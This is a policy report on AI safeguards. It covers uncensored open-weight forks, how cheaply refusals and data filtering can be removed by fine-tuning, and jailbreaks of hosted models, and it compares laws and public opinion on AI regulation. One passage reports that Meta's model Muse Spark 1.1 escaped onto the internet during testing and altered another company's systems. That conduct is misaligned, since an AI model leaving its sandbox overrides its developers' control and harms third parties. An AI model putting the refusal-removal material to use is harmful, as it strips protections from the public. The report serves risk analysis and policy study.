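CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models through their companies' services, with filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what users would encounter, but it can't show whether the American companies are better at training models to refuse. CAISI also did not test altered copies, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

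Both open-weight and hosted models can be weak at refusing hazardous prompts. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced SecureBio's biology test, places Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and the Mistral models in the lower range for refusing them, along with two families of hosted models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4. All of these models scored near the top for answering harmless questions. Companies can still tighten the filters on hosted models, as SecureBio thinks Google did with a later Gemini model, but they can't do this to a copy of Llama that someone has downloaded.

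The word "censored" also causes confusion. In December 2025, CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, as "highly censored in Chinese". CAISI was measuring political censorship, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. It published no results on whether the model refuses harmful requests, but a reader who knows that people call altered models "uncensored" might assume that a highly censored one has strong safeguards.

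### Three counts of uncensored models

Anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it quickly and cheaply, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Three research teams counted the Hugging Face models without refusals and got very different totals.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 models whose safety behaviour someone deliberately changed and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are usually the same altered models compressed to run on ordinary computers. All were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, identified 11,598 uncensored models, and Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* profiled 8,608.

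10a Labs' originals and copies add up to 11,635, which is within 40 of Lin and colleagues' total only by coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted any model that lacks proper safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, had no moderation when its developer released it. 10a Labs counted only models that people had deliberately altered, but its count covered a period that continued into 2026, when people were publishing many more of them.

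The teams also searched in different ways. 10a Labs looked mainly for keywords that publishers use to advertise uncensored models, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. This method would tend to miss an altered model from an unknown account if its name had none of those keywords. Lin and colleagues followed the links between models and the data or other models used to make them, which can find an altered model even when its description doesn't indicate the change.

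10a Labs had an AI model sort the 17,727 search results, and no human checked the sorting. About 30% of the results turned out to be irrelevant. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models from their list and found that all 84 were uncensored, so at least 96% of the full list is probably correct (0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.965). The check can't show how many uncensored models they missed.

Lin and colleagues mapped 17,104 of the 700,000 or so language models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024, and found that 11,598 of them, or 68%, were uncensored. That isn't a fair estimate for the whole site, because the mapped models are unlikely to be typical. Dividing 11,598 by 700,000 gives 1.7%, but this wrongly assumes that none of the 683,000 or so unexamined models were uncensored.

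Sokhansanj's study is the most relevant to refusals because it measured them. 10a Labs, citing the first version of the study, reports that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The figure of 80% given earlier probably comes from a later version. By either figure, the models refused only about a fifth to a quarter of unsafe requests. This rate applies to the models Sokhansanj ran, and he probably did not run all 8,608. Lin and colleagues estimate that each model takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing all of them one after another would take about 60 days.

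10a Labs sells threat intelligence and safety testing for AI systems, so it stands to gain if AI developers worry about misuse. Others can check its counts fairly easily because they come from public pages, but its judgements about what the applications are for deserve more caution. It classified 25% of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious, a category that includes hacking and fraud tools but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards. It considered the remaining 75% ambiguous.

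### Why copies survive when the original is removed

If Hugging Face deletes an altered model, the repackaged copies stay up under other people's accounts. Only 24% of the producers that 10a Labs identified also repackage models, so the person who made a fork usually has no control over its copies. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to other leading platforms.

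10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a site would remove far more by acting against those accounts than by going after individual producers. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says those models persist in copies elsewhere but does not say how many.

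Removing a model can still slow its spread by stopping downloads, as AISI points out. Someone looking for a fork might give up if the obvious links no longer worked. But people who have already downloaded the file keep it, whatever legal duties the person who altered it may have had.

Until late 2025, producers published about 89 original models a month. After a new tool automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month, according to 10a Labs.

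### Why download averages mislead

Download figures can be a misleading measure of how much people use uncensored models, because one popular model can account for most of the average. A single model with 19 million downloads raises the average across Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models by about 1,640 (19,000,000 ÷ 11,598). If every other model on their list had only ten downloads, the average would still be around 1,650.

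Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found a similar imbalance across all of Hugging Face. They used its internal records, counted no more than one download per user per day, and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, so more than half of the models on the site shared the other 2.4%.

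Many model downloads are automatic. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps loading old models without making meaningful use of them. To better estimate real interest, they counted only downloads from each model's first year.

Download figures can also understate how many people use a model. One download may be enough to run a website with thousands of users, and Lin and colleagues describe a paid service of this kind that reportedly has more than 14,000. Hugging Face's figures miss copies that people get from other sites or from friends. Download figures also don't show whether people use a model for something harmless, such as writing a crime novel, or to plan a crime.

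### Whether altered models add to the risk

A fork's marginal risk depends on the attacker's next best source of help. In a hypothetical example, an attacker gets useful help 10% of the time from a web search, 15% from a jailbroken hosted model and 20% from a fork. The fork adds 5 percentage points, because the attacker could have used the hosted model.

If the company then strengthens its safeguards until jailbreaks produce useful help only 2% of the time, a web search becomes the attacker's next best source, and the unchanged fork now adds 10 points. Better protection for hosted models can therefore make unprotected ones matter more. FAR.AI found that attackers could get reliable help from Grok 4.5 for under $300, which suggests that some hosted models were still a realistic alternative to forks in mid-2026.

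#### What OpenAI's test of gpt-oss left out

OpenAI's 2025 study remains important evidence that open models add little to existing capabilities. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges in which it wrote and ran code. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the closed model o3. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, but would not substantially advance what those models could do.

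The study compared models with one another, so it can't show how much the altered model would have helped a real attacker. It also covered only biology and hacking. OpenAI used the results to help decide whether to release gpt-oss.

Comparing each new release with the models already available can be misleading too. If ten developers each published a model slightly more capable than the last, the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first, even though every release had seemed to add little risk.

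#### How far open models lag behind

Since that study, the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models has shortened. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall capabilities and one from four months earlier in hacking skills.

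A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's test of how well models build attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two closed models made in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models on hacking.

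But CAISI had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities. An attacker using the public versions would have to get past those filters, whereas anyone who can run GLM-5.2 can use its full ability. The most useful model to an attacker is the most capable one that will help, which may not be the one with the highest score.

However, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, while 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection are models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit laptops and home graphics cards. The forks most people can run are therefore likely to be much weaker than the models in these comparisons.

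For some harms, it hardly matters how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders already have models that are good enough for this.

#### The trial with novices in a laboratory

Instructions for a dangerous experiment may be of little use to someone who can't carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

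This trial is stronger evidence about people than any test that only scores a model's answers, and it supports the view that refusals matter less for beginners than they might seem to. It doesn't show that AI gave no help. If the participants were in two equal groups and 30% of those without AI could complete a given task, AI would have to raise that to about 52% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A smaller improvement could easily have gone undetected, and might still matter if large numbers of people tried.

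The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025. People with laboratory training might use the same advice better, and later models might give better advice. The results do not carry over to hacking either, because the model can do much of the work itself and the user needs no manual skill. The argument that unprotected models add little is therefore most convincing for beginners in biology and least convincing for cyberattacks.

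### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

AISI considers two measures the most important for managing the risks of open-weight models. One is removing hazardous material from the training data. The other is an audit in which testers have full access to the model and can alter it, as an attacker would.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long this protection lasts in language models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 at current prices. A safeguard more than ten times as durable as the alternatives can still be cheap to remove if the alternatives cost almost nothing to undo.

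Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, then tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn patterns in protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The models don't refuse anything. If filtering works, a user who asks about a virus gets worse predictions.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. Larger models were generally better at predicting the effects of mutations. For viral proteins, however, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. For other proteins they improved 99% as much, so filtering did little harm to the models' legitimate uses.

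The protection was uneven across virus families. In the largest model filtered to remove viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in one measure of performance. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions of mutation effects.

Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more computing power to restore, but even the largest needed at most about $80 of rented time on a specialised chip. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that further training could rapidly restore some of the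 excluded knowledge.

Specialised biological models usually have open weights, and AISI notes that some developers have cited data filtering to justify publishing them. Anyone reversing the filtering would still need the right protein data and enough skill to train a model. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models made predictions, and good predictions are far from enough to produce a working virus.

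## What laws and official agreements require of safeguards

Most rules in force in December 2026 apply to the company that trains a model or offers it to users. Hardly any apply to a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals, although that person can still break laws against hacking, fraud or abusive images by using it. Even for hosted models, few rules require anyone outside the company to test the safeguards.

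### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. A model's provider is normally the company that developed it. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also write technical documentation, but none of these duties requires a model to refuse anything.

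The EU AI Act's duties on dangerous requests apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including through simulated attacks (red-teaming), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Providers can run these tests themselves. The European Commission enforces the duties and can also evaluate models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

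A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators in many cases and to build safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. A company that signs and wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider beforehand how other people will modify them. But PPC Land reported that Meta, whose Llama models are among the best-known open-weight ones, would not sign.

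The Act also has an exemption for open-source models. According to PPC Land, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, so a company that charges business users doesn't qualify. The exemption mostly removes paperwork, so it is a smaller gap in protection than it sounds. An exempt provider can skip the technical documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Models with systemic risk can't be exempt, and other models have no duty to test for dangerous requests even without the exemption.

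### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and explains that modifiers will reach it only in exceptional circumstances.

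A worked example shows how exceptional. The usual estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

threshold = 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

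Suppose that someone fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels:

fine-tuning = 6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Training the model on 10 million tokens would use 500,000 times less computing power than the threshold. Crossing the threshold would require training on 5 trillion tokens. Removing refusals can take far fewer than 10 million tokens. Fifty harmful question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each come to 25,000 tokens, and training on them once would use about 200 million times less computing power than the threshold.

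Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A law firm that adapts a model to legal drafting may well use more computing power than someone who strips out its refusals, so any threshold low enough to cover the person removing refusals would also cover the law firm. A rule aimed at uncensored forks would have to depend on what the alteration did to the model, because the amount of training is a poor indicator of that.

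### The US voluntary framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

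The order calls for a test of what a model can do, but doesn't direct the agencies to check what it refuses. A model should therefore get the same score with excellent safeguards as with none. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker could do once the safeguards fail, but someone who hears that the government has reviewed a model could easily assume that officials tested its safeguards too.

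The administration finalised the framework in August but didn't publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

Reports about open-weight models have also changed. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported that American open-weight models were exempt. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing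 to include open models once they matched the most advanced models. No text has been published, so outsiders can't check whether the White House made this change.

For hosted models, the framework may be less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. Conner wrote the article, so it isn't independent of the criticism in *The Many Open Questions*, but the two interventions are documented.

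The same pressure would do much less about a model that people had already downloaded.

### The White House accord and its audits

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its most advanced models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

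This comes closer than any other federal measure to requiring an outside check on safeguards, but it isn't law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". The text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

In December, the companies agreed to the first dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim for the board committee to meet by then.

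An auditor could therefore start work a month before any standards exist to audit against, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company writes its own standards, a clean audit may also mean less at one company than at another.

Some signatories, including Meta and OpenAI, have published open-weight models, so the accord could lead to better checks before they publish another. It does not address copies that other people later alter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot did not sign it.

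### State laws on frontier models and children's chatbots

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also disclose to what extent they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

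The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but many are too small to be covered. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above was trained with about a sixteenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Someone who fine-tunes a larger model isn't covered either, unless they used that much computing power themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

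State laws on chatbots for children instead regulate the service a user talks to. California's Senate Bill 243, also in effect since January 2026, applies to anyone who operates a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

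This law applies to operators of companion apps whichever model they use, so a company that ran an uncensored fork for Californians would have the same duties as one that ran its own model. But a teenager who ran the same fork on a gaming computer would have no operator, so the law would protect them much less. The law also doesn't require outside testing of whether an operator's protocol works.

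In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the proposal lets states keep their authority over child protection. If Congress adopted the proposal in that form, it would be more likely to override Senate Bill 53 than Senate Bill 243.

### China's refusal test and draft export controls

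China has an unusually direct rule about refusals. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, requires companies that offer chatbots to the public in China to test them on at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse. To pass, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Many of the questions to be refused concern political content, so passing is weak evidence that a chatbot will refuse requests about weapons or hacking. The standard doesn't apply to a copy of the model that someone runs privately.

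The export controls China proposed on 16 October 2026 concern who may receive Chinese technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives other open-source exports a simpler licensing process. Weights that people can already download, such as GLM-5.3's, would therefore seem exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. However, an export licence doesn't make a model refuse anything, and AsiaOne mentions no test of safeguards.

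### Rules that can reach uncensored forks

Laws against harmful acts apply whatever model a person uses. Trump's June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network with a forked model commits the same crime as someone who does it with a jailbroken hosted model.

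The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not require safeguards in AI models, because it applies to people who publish the images and sites that display them.

These laws mostly apply after someone has attempted or done harm. When someone runs a modified copy of a model on a private computer, there is no account monitoring to reveal a plan earlier. Punishment may still deter a fraudster who expects to keep working for years, but it's less likely to deter someone who is planning a mass killing and doesn't expect to survive it.

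Lawmakers can also act against tools made for abuse. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to create child sexual abuse images. The offence covers a fork made for that purpose even if nobody has used it. But such an offence depends on the tool having an identifiable criminal purpose, so a fork that answers every question, including those from novelists and security researchers, would be much harder to prohibit in this way.

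MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes going further by banning open-weight models that fail a government risk review. Critics object that published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that American law can reach both. Like removing forks from Hugging Face, a ban would deter some casual users but not people who already have the weights. Smaller forks can also run on a laptop without a cloud company.

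### The rules compared by route

| Rule | Hosted model | Open-weight original | Uncensored fork | Who tests the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Yes | Yes, despite the open-source exemption | Only if the alteration took over a third of the original training compute | The provider, and the Commission if it chooses |
| US voluntary framework | Yes, if the developer takes part | Unclear | No | Nobody under the June order, which asks for a test of hacking ability |
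| White House accord | The six signatories' most advanced models | The same, before release | No | An internal team and a hired auditor |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | No, unless the person altering it used that much compute | The developer, which must publish its approach |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | If it runs a companion chatbot | If someone offers it as a companion chatbot | If someone offers it as a companion chatbot | No outside test required |
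| China's draft export controls | Not when foreigners use it online | Exempt if already public | Probably exempt if already public | Nobody |
| Laws on hacking, fraud and intimate images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

The "Yes" entries in the last row mean that a user can break these laws with any model. These laws don't place a duty on the model's developer.

### Which gaps have a reason on record

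Regulatory complacency requires a mistaken belief about safeguards. Rule-makers who leave a gap for another reason, and explain that reason, aren't complacent, even if they chose badly.

A Commission spokesperson explained the one-third threshold to The Stack, saying that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened" with a provider's obligations. This is a good reason to exempt the law firm in the example above. The spokesperson didn't address people who remove refusals on purpose, but also didn't claim that refusals will keep working. The Act's preamble justifies the open-source exemption on the grounds that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

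Trump's June order gives a similar reason for not requiring licences. Its opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". AsiaOne reports no specific reason for China's exemption, but one plausible practical reason is that an export licence can't recall something anyone can already download.

The most important gap without an official explanation is the reported exclusion of open-weight models from the US framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the White House hadn't commented on the exclusion, and suggested two likely motives. One is that a safety review might be "toothless" because anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights. The other is that the administration may want American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. National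 Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open source. MacCarthy instead attributes the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

If any of these accounts is right, the exclusion didn't happen because officials trusted refusals too much. Officials who thought a review would be ineffective would have understood how easily people can remove refusals.

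That would still be a weak argument against this particular review, because the government's test measures hacking ability, which an uncensored fork keeps. Testing an open model before its release would show roughly what its forks could do and give defenders up to 30 days to prepare. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. That's true, but a company can guard against this on its own servers and can't once the weights are public.

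MacCarthy's example of Meta is more persuasive. During testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, the newer model would face less government review because its weights would be public.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exclusion by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same process would create paperwork without giving equal protection. This reason is coherent, but it comes from a newspaper commentary and doesn't establish the government's own reason.

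The law may also limit what the government can do. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. These limits matter most for compulsory rules, so they are a poor explanation for leaving open models out of a voluntary review, which a developer could decline.

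There is no official explanation for why the accord doesn't mention altered copies, either. The simplest explanation is that the six companies promised only what they could do themselves, and none of them can audit a stranger's copy. The lack of a deadline for finishing the audits is harder to excuse this way, because the companies choose their own auditors and could have agreed on a date with them.

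## Whether mistaken beliefs weaken regulation

Officials have given reasons for most of the gaps in AI rules, and those reasons don't depend on models' refusals working. But the stated reasons may be incomplete. Officials also respond to voters, who might demand stricter rules if they knew how easily someone can remove a model's refusals.

The claim that mistaken beliefs weaken regulation has three parts: people or officials overrate safeguards, they therefore see less need for rules, and the rules end up weaker as a result. The claim fails if any part is false. For example, a public that badly overrates safeguards does not weaken regulation if it wants strict rules anyway, or if ministers ignore what it wants.

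Even if every link holds, the effect may be small. Suppose half of voters overrate safeguards, and this makes them 10 percentage points less likely to support a rule that 65% of all voters favour. Correcting their mistake would raise support to 70% (65 + 0.5 × 10), but the rule already had a majority. The same 5 points would matter more for a rule with 48% support, because they would give it a majority. False reassurance could also make voters care less about a rule they still tell pollsters they support.

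### How many people want rules

Some of the highest figures come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

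The wording of the question on standards may have influenced the answers. It described guardrails that companies would have to build in, for instance to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons. Respondents who had assumed that companies already do this could have inferred from the question that they don't. They may therefore have dropped the mistaken belief before answering, in which case their answers wouldn't show how it affects support for standards.

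A survey by a university research centre, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, used a plainer question and also found strong support for regulation. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little.

In a 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 89% of people in Britain supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports an earlier survey, by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% of people said laws on AI would make them more comfortable with it, up from 62% in 2023. Many more people used chatbots by then than in 2023,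 so, at least on this measure, growing familiarity with them hadn't reduced the demand for rules.

The British public's demand for AI regulation hasn't produced a law. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the institute released its 2025 results a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed a general AI bill for the foreseeable future. In Britain, the obstacle to regulation seems to be that the government doesn't act on what the public wants.

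### Whether trusting people want fewer rules

Even if a large majority supports regulation, the people who trust safeguards most may be complacent. To find out, researchers have to compare people who trust AI or its makers with people who don't.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, as did those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If this trust were a major source of complacency, people who had it should have wanted less regulation.

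The knowledge result is weak evidence of how well people understand safeguards, because the correct answers to the three questions were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone could get all three right and still think that every copy of a model refuses the same requests.

The study may also have missed an indirect effect of trust. Trust in a company had no separate effect on support for rules, but it may reduce support by making AI seem less risky. The researchers estimated the effects of trust and perceived risk in the same analysis, which in effect compares people who see the same amount of risk, so they would not have detected this.

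In Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of US adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% would put speed first. Of those who would keep the rules, 30% at least somewhat trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. At first glance, this difference looks like evidence that trust in AI makes people complacent.

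The gap nearly disappears if the question is how many trusting people want rules. About 31% of all respondents trusted AI, so:

share of people who trust AI and would keep the rules = (0.80 × 0.30) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 77%

share of everyone else who would keep the rules = (0.80 × 0.70) ÷ 0.69 ≈ 81%

People who trust AI are more likely than others to put speed first, but more than three-quarters of them still want the rules. Trust in an AI's fairness differs from trust in its refusals, though people who have one may well have the other.

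General optimism about AI seems to matter more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Confidence in safeguards might be one reason for this optimism, but people have other reasons, such as the benefits to medical research that 57% of all respondents expected. Only 7% of the sample expected a very positive impact, too few to hold back regulation through their votes.

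### Experiments on reassurance

The best evidence that reassurance can change what people demand comes from experiments, although none of them tested beliefs about refusals.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning a new data centre in their area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred a ban. When the alternative came with mandatory guardrails, 38% did, so the promise of protection led some people to give up a stricter demand.

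Voters who stopped supporting the ban had a good reason, because the law in the second question would have protected them. Complacency would mean giving up the demand for a ban because of voluntary safeguards that a company could drop. The guardrails also included worker retraining, so some voters may have changed their minds because of jobs. A closer test of complacency would be to offer a third option, a data centre whose owners promised voluntary safeguards, and measure whether support for the ban fell as far.

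#### Do people assume that safeguards exist?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 experiment in which participants imagined working for a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model could have experiences of its own. One group learned nothing more, another read that there were no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and a third read that such safeguards existed. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

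| Average support | No information | No safeguards | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |

Among the public, learning that safeguards were absent cut support by 0.74 points, while learning that they existed raised it by only 0.21. In the two samples combined, support did not differ significantly between people who read about safeguards and people who read nothing.

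One explanation is that people assume safeguards by default. If the public's score without information is a weighted average of the other two scores, the weight shows how likely people thought it was that safeguards existed. Calling that likelihood *p*:

0.25*p* − 0.70(1 − *p*) = 0.04, so *p* ≈ 0.78

The public would then have behaved as if there were a 78% chance that the project had safeguards. The same calculation gives about 98% for the AI researchers.

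But people who read nothing may have made no assumption, because they may not have thought about an AI in pain until the second version of the story mentioned it. The results would be the same either way. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking the first group afterwards whether they had pictured any safeguards. The distinction may not matter much for regulation, since someone who has never thought about people removing a model's refusals is no more likely to demand a rule about it than someone who thinks it can't happen.

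If people react to AI misuse in the same way, a company that advertises its safeguards would gain little support, because most people already assume they exist. News that uncensored forks have almost no safeguards could change opinions much more. Expecting the same reaction is a big assumption, though, because the safeguards in the experiment protected the AI rather than the public, and opposing a company's project is different from supporting a law.

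#### When companies regulate themselves

The most relevant study of how voluntary measures affect support for laws is about pollution. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

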